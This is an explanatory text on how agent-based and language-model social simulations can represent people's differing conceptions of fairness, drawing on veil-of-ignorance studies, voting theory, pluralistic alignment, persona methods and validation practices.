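Equal votes may also be unfair if people have unequal stakes. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk listed by the AI & Humanity Lab, uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A household that would lose its only water supply has a stronger claim than one whose bill would rise slightly, but equal votes give both households the same weight.

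In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three ways of involving people in an AI system's training: crowdsourcing, training on human ratings, and training on written principles. They argue that when people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives us enough reason to think that the system's answers are right or that the system has the authority to give them. They would rather hold AI accountable the way democracies hold unelected officials accountable. People generally accept a public health official's decisions because elected bodies oversee the official, who can also give reasons that others can challenge. A modeller could apply this by publishing the agents' fairness rule and letting residents challenge it before a city acts on the simulation's results.

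### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls proposed another procedure, a thought experiment in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their position in society or even their own moral beliefs, so they can't favour themselves.

Philosophers disagree about what people would choose if they didn't know which position they would hold. Suppose four people harvest trees, and an AI assistant can either raise the worst-placed person's harvest from 2 trees to 6 or the best-placed person's from 10 to 20. Someone equally likely to be any of the four gains 1 tree on average from the first option and 2.5 from the second. Rawls expected people to protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to choose the larger average gain.

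Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested this in five online studies, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They recruited 2,508 fluent English speakers living in the United Kingdom through the survey platform Prolific, and analysed responses from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four whose fields had different numbers of trees. The other three members were bots, though participants learned this beforehand only in study 4. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. People behind the veil chose before they learned which field they had, while the comparison group already knew. An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the disadvantaged:

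| Study | People recruited | Version | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the harvest | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | The same, with a larger sample | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with moving figures | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

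If half of a comparison group chose to help the disadvantaged, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of the people behind the veil did. The two largest studies give the most reliable estimates. In study 5, participants saw charts of the outcomes but no description of the principles. That study was too small to show that the veil has no effect without a description, but the phrase "most disadvantaged" may account for some of the effect in the other studies.

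Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people kept to their choice after the veil was lifted. Participants received a new field and said which principle they would choose for another round. In study 2, some disadvantaged participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged then received a better field. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept the principle, compared with 30% of the comparison group.

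That gap probably overstates how much the veil strengthened people's commitment. Participants in the comparison group knew the principle would benefit them when they chose it, so many probably chose it out of self-interest and had reason to switch once their field improved. Those behind the veil couldn't have chosen it for that reason. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping the principle.

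The experiment's veil hid less than the one Rawls imagined. It concealed people's fields but not their moral beliefs, so British residents could still apply whatever norms they had learned. The inequality in the harvest also came from luck, which people in different countries judge very differently. The same procedure in India or China might produce another principle that would be just as fair there. Weidinger and colleagues call for cross-cultural studies, though they note that other uses of the veil have produced fairly stable results across cultures. They also suggest offering more than two principles, because participants in some earlier experiments preferred to guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total.

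### Why voting doesn't remove the value choice

If people still disagree after deliberating, someone has to combine their views. Suppose three villagers rank three ways to divide a harvest:

| Villager | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Equal shares | By work | By need |
| Ben | By work | By need | Equal shares |
| Chloe | By need | Equal shares | By work |

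Asha and Chloe prefer equal shares to division by work. Asha and Ben prefer division by work to division by need. But Ben and Chloe prefer division by need to equal shares. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle, although each villager's own ranking is consistent.

If the villagers vote on two options first and then compare the winner with the third, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the first vote is between equal shares and division by work, division by need wins in the end. If it is between work and need, equal shares win, and if it is between need and equal shares, division by work wins.

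Giving 2 points to each first choice and 1 to each second choice leaves every option with 3 points, so the village needs a tie-breaker. Each possible tie-breaker reflects a value. Keeping the current rule favours whoever benefits from it, while a lottery gives all three views an equal chance. Following the poorest villager's ranking gives priority to the worst-off. Asking how strongly each villager feels is closer to utilitarianism, and it requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings.

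The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule has to turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Suppose also that the group must prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet these conditions make one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. Designers of a voting rule therefore have to decide which condition to give up.

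People who disagree about what is fair can sometimes still reach a clear answer by voting. If they vote on a single tax rate and everyone prefers rates closer to their own ideal, the median ideal rate beats every alternative in a majority vote. This is why the median vote in Tsvetkova and colleagues' tax model gives a clear answer. But to use this method, the modeller first has to reduce fairness to a single number.

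Measuring approval instead of counting votes doesn't avoid the choice either. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes "maximum equal approval". On a controversial topic, an AI should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side consider a fair representation of their view, with the same percentage approving on both sides. Read strictly, this rule ranks an answer that 60% of each side approves above one that 90% of one side and 70% of the other approve, because it puts equality between the sides ahead of higher approval on both.

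A single agent with several values faces a similar problem. *The Specification Trap* (2025) considers a system that keeps its values separate and narrows its options to those that can't be improved on one value without losing on another. The system still has to choose among the remaining options, which requires a hidden weighting of the values, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision each time.

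### Is the isolated agent the right starting point?

Voting and utility formulas both start with separate individuals who already have preferences. Relational views of ethics question that starting point. Gabriel mentions ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African philosophical tradition which holds that "a person is a person through other persons". Such an ethic centers on mutual recognition and maintaining the bonds between people. *Alignment is social* makes a related criticism of AI research, arguing that even methods that include many viewpoints only reconcile individual preferences, without a sound theory of how human societies work.

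The strongest reason for a modeller to take this seriously is that some behaviour, such as the Au and Gnau's refusal of generous offers, makes little sense without relationships. In a relational model, agents would track their ties to others, such as who has helped whom, and judge an offer partly by its effect on those ties. They could then prefer an unequal split that continued a long exchange of favours to an equal one that ended it.

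A defender of individual agents could reply that an agent's formula can include a preference for good relationships. That may be enough to reproduce behaviour, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks a relationship matters in itself, whether or not either person prefers to keep it.

The main objection to basing agents' values on ubuntu is that close relationships can be oppressive. A rule that makes agents preserve their relationships may keep a servant loyal to an abusive master, so the designer needs some way to decide which relationships deserve protection. It would also be a mistake to use ubuntu for every African agent, because it is a philosophical tradition and doesn't describe how Africans actually behave.

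### Matching the grounds to the purpose

If a simulation is meant to predict what people will do, its agents should follow the norms those people actually follow. What a community's members believe is a matter of fact that they can't settle by vote, and a model whose agents follow Rawls's principles will predict badly wherever real voters don't follow them. The relational view is still useful because it suggests variables, such as debts and friendships, that the modeller might otherwise not measure. Affected people should have a say in what the model predicts and which errors matter most.

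Choosing one ethical theory works well for exploration. *Computer Simulations of Ethics* argues that simulating ethical theories allows experiments that would be impossible in real life. Reasonable disagreement about the theory does little harm if the researcher states the result conditionally, for example "if everyone followed maximin, this would happen". A critic can then run the same society with a different theory.

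The case for a fair procedure is strongest when the purpose is to design an agent or policy that ought to be fair, because real people will have to live with the result. Widely accepted rights can limit what the procedure may decide, so that a majority can't vote to let a minority starve. Participants can draw proposals and arguments from moral theories, and use surveys to learn which proposals people would resist. Different communities may still reach different decisions, and Kasirzadeh argues that there is no single correct way to implement pluralism.

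### Do people want AI agents to follow human norms?

People may not judge an agent that allocates money for real people by the norms they apply to one another. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied this in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, using representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States with 2,658 people in total. Participants rated how socially appropriate various actions were and could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer. The ratings therefore show what people think the shared norm is, which may differ from their own opinion.

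In the first experiment, 1,153 British participants rated 11 ways to divide 10 pounds in a dictator game. Either a person made the decision, or a language model made it on the person's behalf. Participants rated the equal split most appropriate in both cases. But they rated eight of the 11 divisions as less appropriate when a language model made them, including every division that favoured the dictator.

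Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people object to ungenerous decisions by machines. Some participants may also have objected to letting a language model decide at all, since even the equal split lost about 0.20 points on a scale from −1 to 1, almost as much as giving away 4 pounds did (0.21).

In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. They considered it more acceptable to reject an offer of more than half when it came from a language model than when it came from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that such an offer seems unfair to the person whose money the model is giving away. For low offers, judgments did not differ significantly between the two. Participants found it about as acceptable for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so.

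An agent that represents a person in a simulation should therefore follow the norms people apply to one another, while an agent that bargains for a real client may have to meet somewhat different expectations. A model of a market where people trade with AI agents would need both sets of norms. This evidence comes from only two rich Western countries and concerns people's judgements rather than their behaviour. In an earlier experiment that Niszczota and Antoniou describe, people who played against an AI were less likely to reject generous offers from it than from a human.

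## How can one simulation represent several conceptions of fairness?

People in the same society disagree about fairness, and a simulation in which every agent follows the same norm leaves out that disagreement. Modellers can give agents different views, build personas from people's survey answers, have agents with different cultural positions debate, or rerun the simulation under each norm. These methods represent disagreement in different senses.

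### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which an AI system can represent diverse values. Suppose someone asks a model how two workers should divide 6 dollars that one of them won by luck:

- **Overton pluralism** means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. The model would present the case for letting the winner keep everything, for an equal split and for divisions in between.
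- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a chosen view. When told to answer as a libertarian, the model would leave the winner with 6 dollars.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a particular population does. If 36% of the population would leave the winner with everything, the model would do so 36% of the time.

A system may be unable to combine all these kinds of pluralism, since a reply that lists every view can't also match how often people hold each one. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and the reply may make a rare view look as well supported as a common one. Steering a model with a broad label can produce a stereotype. A model that matches a population will repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

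*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that researchers must say whose judgements define success, whether those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. A simulation that matches Norwegians overall could still misrepresent poor Norwegians.

Sorensen and colleagues wrote about AI models, but the same distinction applies to simulated societies:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What can fail | Kind of pluralism |
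|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed population | Measured shares of each fairness view | One society whose members disagree | The shares are wrong, or many people fit none of the types | Distributional |
| Value-based personas | Individuals' survey answers | Simulated answers for a population | The answers vary too little, or agents don't act on their values | Steerable for each agent, distributional for the population |
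| Cultural debate | One persona for each culture | A joint answer and a transcript | The personas are stereotypes, or the joint answer hides disagreement | Overton, if the answer keeps the disagreements |
| Separate runs | One norm for each run | One outcome for each norm | The modeller omits a norm, or the result depends on people disagreeing | Steerable in each run, Overton across the runs |

### One vote in five societies

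The following example compares mixed populations with separate runs. All its numbers are invented.

A society has 100 agents. Each earns 10 dollars, plus 20 if it is lucky and another 20 if it is productive. Half the agents are lucky and half are productive, and the two traits are unrelated. So 25 agents are neither and earn 10 dollars, 25 are only lucky and 25 only productive, all earning 30, and 25 are both and earn 50. As in Tsvetkova and colleagues' model, the agents vote on a flat tax, the median vote sets the rate, and everyone gets an equal share of the revenue.

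Each agent votes for the rate it considers fair, regardless of its income. Egalitarians vote for 100% and libertarians for 0%. Meritocrats vote for 50%, because luck causes half of the inequality.

| Population | Egalitarians | Meritocrats | Libertarians | Tax rate | Agents who think the rate is fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All egalitarian | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| All meritocrat | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 100 |
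| All libertarian | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Mix A | 40 | 20 | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Mix B | 25 | 20 | 55 | 0% | 55 |

The tax rate and the effect of new information both depend on the mix. Mix B has the same number of meritocrats as mix A, but 15 of the egalitarians are replaced with libertarians, which lowers the rate from 50% to zero. If the agents learn that luck caused three quarters of the inequality, the meritocrats vote for 75%, and the rate rises to 75% in mix A but stays at zero in mix B.

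In all five societies, agents who are only lucky and agents who are only productive end up with the same income, 30 dollars. A flat tax treats equal earnings equally, so no vote on the rate can favour one group over the other. Even a society of meritocrats, who want 40 dollars for every productive agent and 20 for everyone else, can't get that distribution. In this model, the design of the tax produces this result whichever norms the agents hold.

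The three uniform societies produce every tax rate in the table, but everyone in each society thinks its rate is fair. In mix A, 80 of the 100 agents think the rate is unfair. Separate runs can therefore show the effects of a norm, but not the protests, strikes or failed negotiations that happen because people hold different norms.

Modellers can also run a simulation across many kinds of society and record where each conclusion holds. De Wildt and van de Poel (2024), in *Modelling Value Change*, did this with a model in which a society's values respond to moral problems caused by its technologies. They ran it many times to examine which conditions led to phenomena such as moral revolutions, in which values change radically and quickly. They point out that reproducing such phenomena makes a theory more convincing but doesn't show that it is empirically correct. For the tax vote, this method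 would show in which mixes the tax passes.

Such a map is useful because measured shares are uncertain. In the 60-country spectator experiment, about a third of each national sample saw the situation that reveals the libertarian share. In a sample of 1,000, that is about 330 people, so if the measured share is 55%, the population share could easily be anywhere from 50% to 60%. Random assignment adds more uncertainty. If a program draws each agent's view using mix B's percentages, instead of fixing how many agents hold each view, libertarians lack a majority in almost one run in five, and in those runs the tax is no longer zero.

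A modeller who lacks data on what share of people hold each view might have a language model infer each agent's view from its age, sex and region, but these inferences can be badly wrong. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* compared simulated Korean citizens with survey results. Of 110 comparisons in which the surveyed demographic groups differed in their support for a position, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49 and in the opposite direction in 51.

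### Personas built from values

A rule-based agent needs only a fairness type, but a language-model agent needs a description. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels and colleagues based that description on a person's values instead of their nationality or demographics. They used the ten World Values Survey items that place people on the traditional–secular and survival–self-expression scales. A language model wrote one sentence beginning with "You" for each possible answer. Each persona combines the sentences that match a real respondent's answers.

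The sentences worked better when they discouraged the model from drawing wider conclusions, such as assuming that someone who opposes homosexuality must be conservative about everything. Fairness personas would probably need similar care, because someone who would split a lottery prize doesn't necessarily favour high taxes.

Abels and colleagues tested 12 models on 35 other questions from the survey, using respondents from ten countries and territories. They averaged the answers over each population's personas and compared the result with the real average. In most combinations of model and country, value personas had a lower error than prompts that gave only a nationality or demographic details. The largest improvements were for populations that models usually represent badly, such as Ghanaians. Adding nationality to the value personas made only a modest difference.

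These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to avoid national stereotypes, but they don't show that the personas have accurate fairness norms. Some of the test questions, such as how important religion is, are close to the values described in the personas. Only a few concern redistribution, and none asks people to distinguish luck from merit. A modeller interested in that distinction would have to add people's answers about it to the personas.

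The simulated answers also varied less than people's. One likely cause is the tuning that follows a model's initial training. When Sorensen and colleagues compared older models before and after tuning, the tuned versions always matched the spread of opinions in Japan, the United States and Germany less closely.

Raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes its answers more random, adds variety but also moves the average towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a persona answers 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 81%, 18% and 1%, for an average of 1.20. Flattening these probabilities to 63%, 30% and 7% raises the average to 1.44. Abels and colleagues avoid this by making each new probability proportional to

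p^(1/T) × exp(β × r)

where p is the original probability, r is the number of the answer and T is the temperature. They choose β so that the average stays at 1.20, and set T by looking at how much people's answers vary on the other questions. The calibrated answers matched the variety of human answers much better.

This makes each persona less predictable, but it doesn't give the personas lasting differences of opinion. In one hypothetical society, half of the people always let a lottery winner keep the money and half always split it. In another, everyone tosses a coin each time to decide. A single survey question would get the same distribution of answers in both, but only the first society has two stable camps that could form parties or refuse to trade with each other.

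*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) identifies stable individual differences as the main thing synthetic respondents still lack. It finds that their answers closely match what a persona's traits, especially values, would predict, but only weakly match the real individuals' answers. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), which covers only the United States, personas improved as researchers included more of people's earlier answers from the same domain. Personas built from answers in other domains rarely did better than a prompt with a single demographic attribute.

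### Debates between cultural positions

A modeller can have agents debate without knowing how many people hold each view. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives five agents personas from different regions: an urban planner in Amsterdam, a student from Guangzhou, a health worker in Nairobi, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai. Each agent answers a question independently, then reads the other answers and revises its own, looking for common ground and replacing culture-specific details with general principles. Another model combines the five revised answers.

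Tan and colleagues tested this on 100 English questions about food, festivals, etiquette, habits and customs. Eight language models judged an average of 57.6% of GPT-4o's debated answers free of cultural bias, compared with 47.6% of its direct answers. In a vote among judges with different cultural personas, the figures were 86% and 69%.

The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the eight judges disagreed so much. For the same set of direct answers, one judge found 10% free of bias and another found 99%. The debaters were also told to remove the kind of detail that the judges were looking for, so the study's design accounts for part of the improvement.

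Removing cultural details does little harm in an answer about food, but in a fairness simulation it could eliminate the disagreement the simulation is meant to study. A compromise between an egalitarian and a libertarian represents neither view. More debate can make the problem worse. In one test, a third round reduced the share of answers judged free of bias from 80% to 64%, and Tan and colleagues suspect that the extra round removed valuable cultural nuances.

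The debate also has one person speak for each region. An Amsterdam planner can't represent both Norwegians and Americans, who disagree about luck. Such a debate is better for finding arguments and proposals than for estimating what people from those regions would agree on. A modeller could then put those arguments and proposals to a mixed population. Publishing the first-round answers alongside the joint answer would preserve the range of views.

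### Measuring one outcome in several ways

Agents with different views will judge the same outcome differently, so modellers should report more than one measure of fairness. The next table returns to the invented vote and adds a scheme that wasn't on the ballot, which equalises only what came from luck. Amounts are in dollars:

| Outcome | Gini | Lowest income | Gap between lucky and unlucky | Gap between productive and unproductive | Total money moved |
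|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.25 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 50% flat tax | 0.125 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 250 |
| 100% flat tax | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Luck-only scheme | 0.17 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 500 |

An egalitarian comparing the 50% tax with the luck-only scheme would choose the tax because it produces a lower Gini. A meritocrat would choose the luck-only scheme, which removes the effect of luck and preserves the reward for productivity. A libertarian would dislike both but might prefer the tax because it redistributes less money. A researcher who published only the Gini would favor the egalitarian's view, perhaps without noticing.

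Sorensen and colleagues recommend a similar practice for testing AI models. Researchers should report every objective separately, and anyone who combines them into one score should state the formula so that others can try a different one. They describe a family of formulas that, applied to incomes, becomes

welfare = (average of income^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

At α = 0, welfare is just the average income. A higher α gives more weight to the poor, and as α grows without limit, only the lowest income counts, as under maximin. (At α = 1, a geometric mean replaces the formula.)

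Trying many values of α still leaves out the meritocrats' view of fairness. At α = 2, the 50% tax scores 28.2 and the luck-only scheme scores 26.7. No value of α ranks the luck-only scheme higher, because the formula considers only people's incomes, not their causes.

### Testing against held-out human answers

To test a simulated society, researchers need human data that they didn't use to build it, collected from the group that the agents represent. For the tax model, they could use half of a national sample to estimate what share of people hold each of the three views, then predict how the other half would vote.

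Matching the winning tax rate would not be enough to tell the all-meritocrat society from mix A, because both choose 50%. When *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared language models with organisations' ways of making decisions, it found the same problem in one domain, where models reached similar accuracy despite following the decision process to very different degrees. In the tax example, asking agents whether they consider the rate fair would separate the two societies, since 100 do in one and 20 in the other.

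*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses a stricter test. It builds each persona from a real person's earlier survey answers and compares the persona's predictions with the same person's later answers. It also checks the results for subgroups and the whole population. All these levels matter because errors can cancel out. A simulation might have the right number of libertarians but make the poor libertarian instead of the rich. That error would matter in any model where the rich have more political influence.

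Many researchers check only the average behaviour of their simulated agents. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 social simulations that used language models. Fourteen included some comparison with human data or established findings, which always covered average behaviour. Only nine included a check of how much behaviour varied, and seven of those showed less variation than among people.

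### How much a simulation can support

Wu and colleagues propose that researchers base the claims they make on the results of these checks. If the agents' average behaviour is right but they vary too little, researchers should limit themselves to qualitative patterns across the group, such as whether support for a tax rises or falls. Exact percentages need more caution, and individual agents' decisions are a poor basis for conclusions about people. If the average is wrong too, researchers may learn little from the simulation about the society it represents.

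They also suggest asking whether the research question would still be answerable if every agent were replaced by the population's average. The vote in mix B fails this test because 100 average agents would adopt a rate of 35% instead of zero. A language model that makes agents too similar would therefore be unsuitable for predicting that vote. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the field still has to decide how much variation is enough. In the meantime, they recommend testing whether results survive changes to prompts, persona descriptions, starting conditions and model settings, and looking for published findings that contradict the results.

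The 2022 draft code of ethics for agent-based social simulation covers the whole research project, and several of its 15 provisions apply directly to fairness norms. Under the code, modellers should be open about their own beliefs and any contested conclusions they expect the model to support, watch for bias in their data and theories, and involve the people they are modelling. They should also avoid representing any group inappropriately or inequitably, and plan for unintended uses of the model.

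The draft code is meant as a starting point for the field to revise, and it leaves a lot to interpretation. One modeller might think equitable representation requires equal accuracy for every group, while another might think it requires including every group's view. *Ethical Dimensions to Empirical Applications of Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Polhill, Borit and colleagues, 2025) builds on the code and focuses particularly on empirical applications. Mistakes about norms are more serious in these applications than in an abstract model, because real people may have to live with the resulting policy.

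### What to disclose

Readers can judge a simulation's fairness norms only if they know whose norms they are, what data they came from and who chose them. The choice of agents is only part of this. Perello-Moragues and colleagues separate the ethics of the model, including the values in its agents and policies, from the ethics of the system that supports policy-making and of how people use that system. A disclosure for a hypothetical tax model of Tanzania might read:

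- **Whose norms:** The agents represent adults in Tanzania as a whole. They don't represent the Hadza or any other particular community.
- **From what data:** The shares of the three fairness views are estimates from about 1,000 people who took part in a spectator experiment in 2018. The model assigns views to agents at random and leaves out people who fit none of the three.
- **Chosen by whom:** Two researchers chose the three views and decided that agents could vote only on a flat tax. A panel of residents chose the measures of fairness, but had no say in what was on the ballot.
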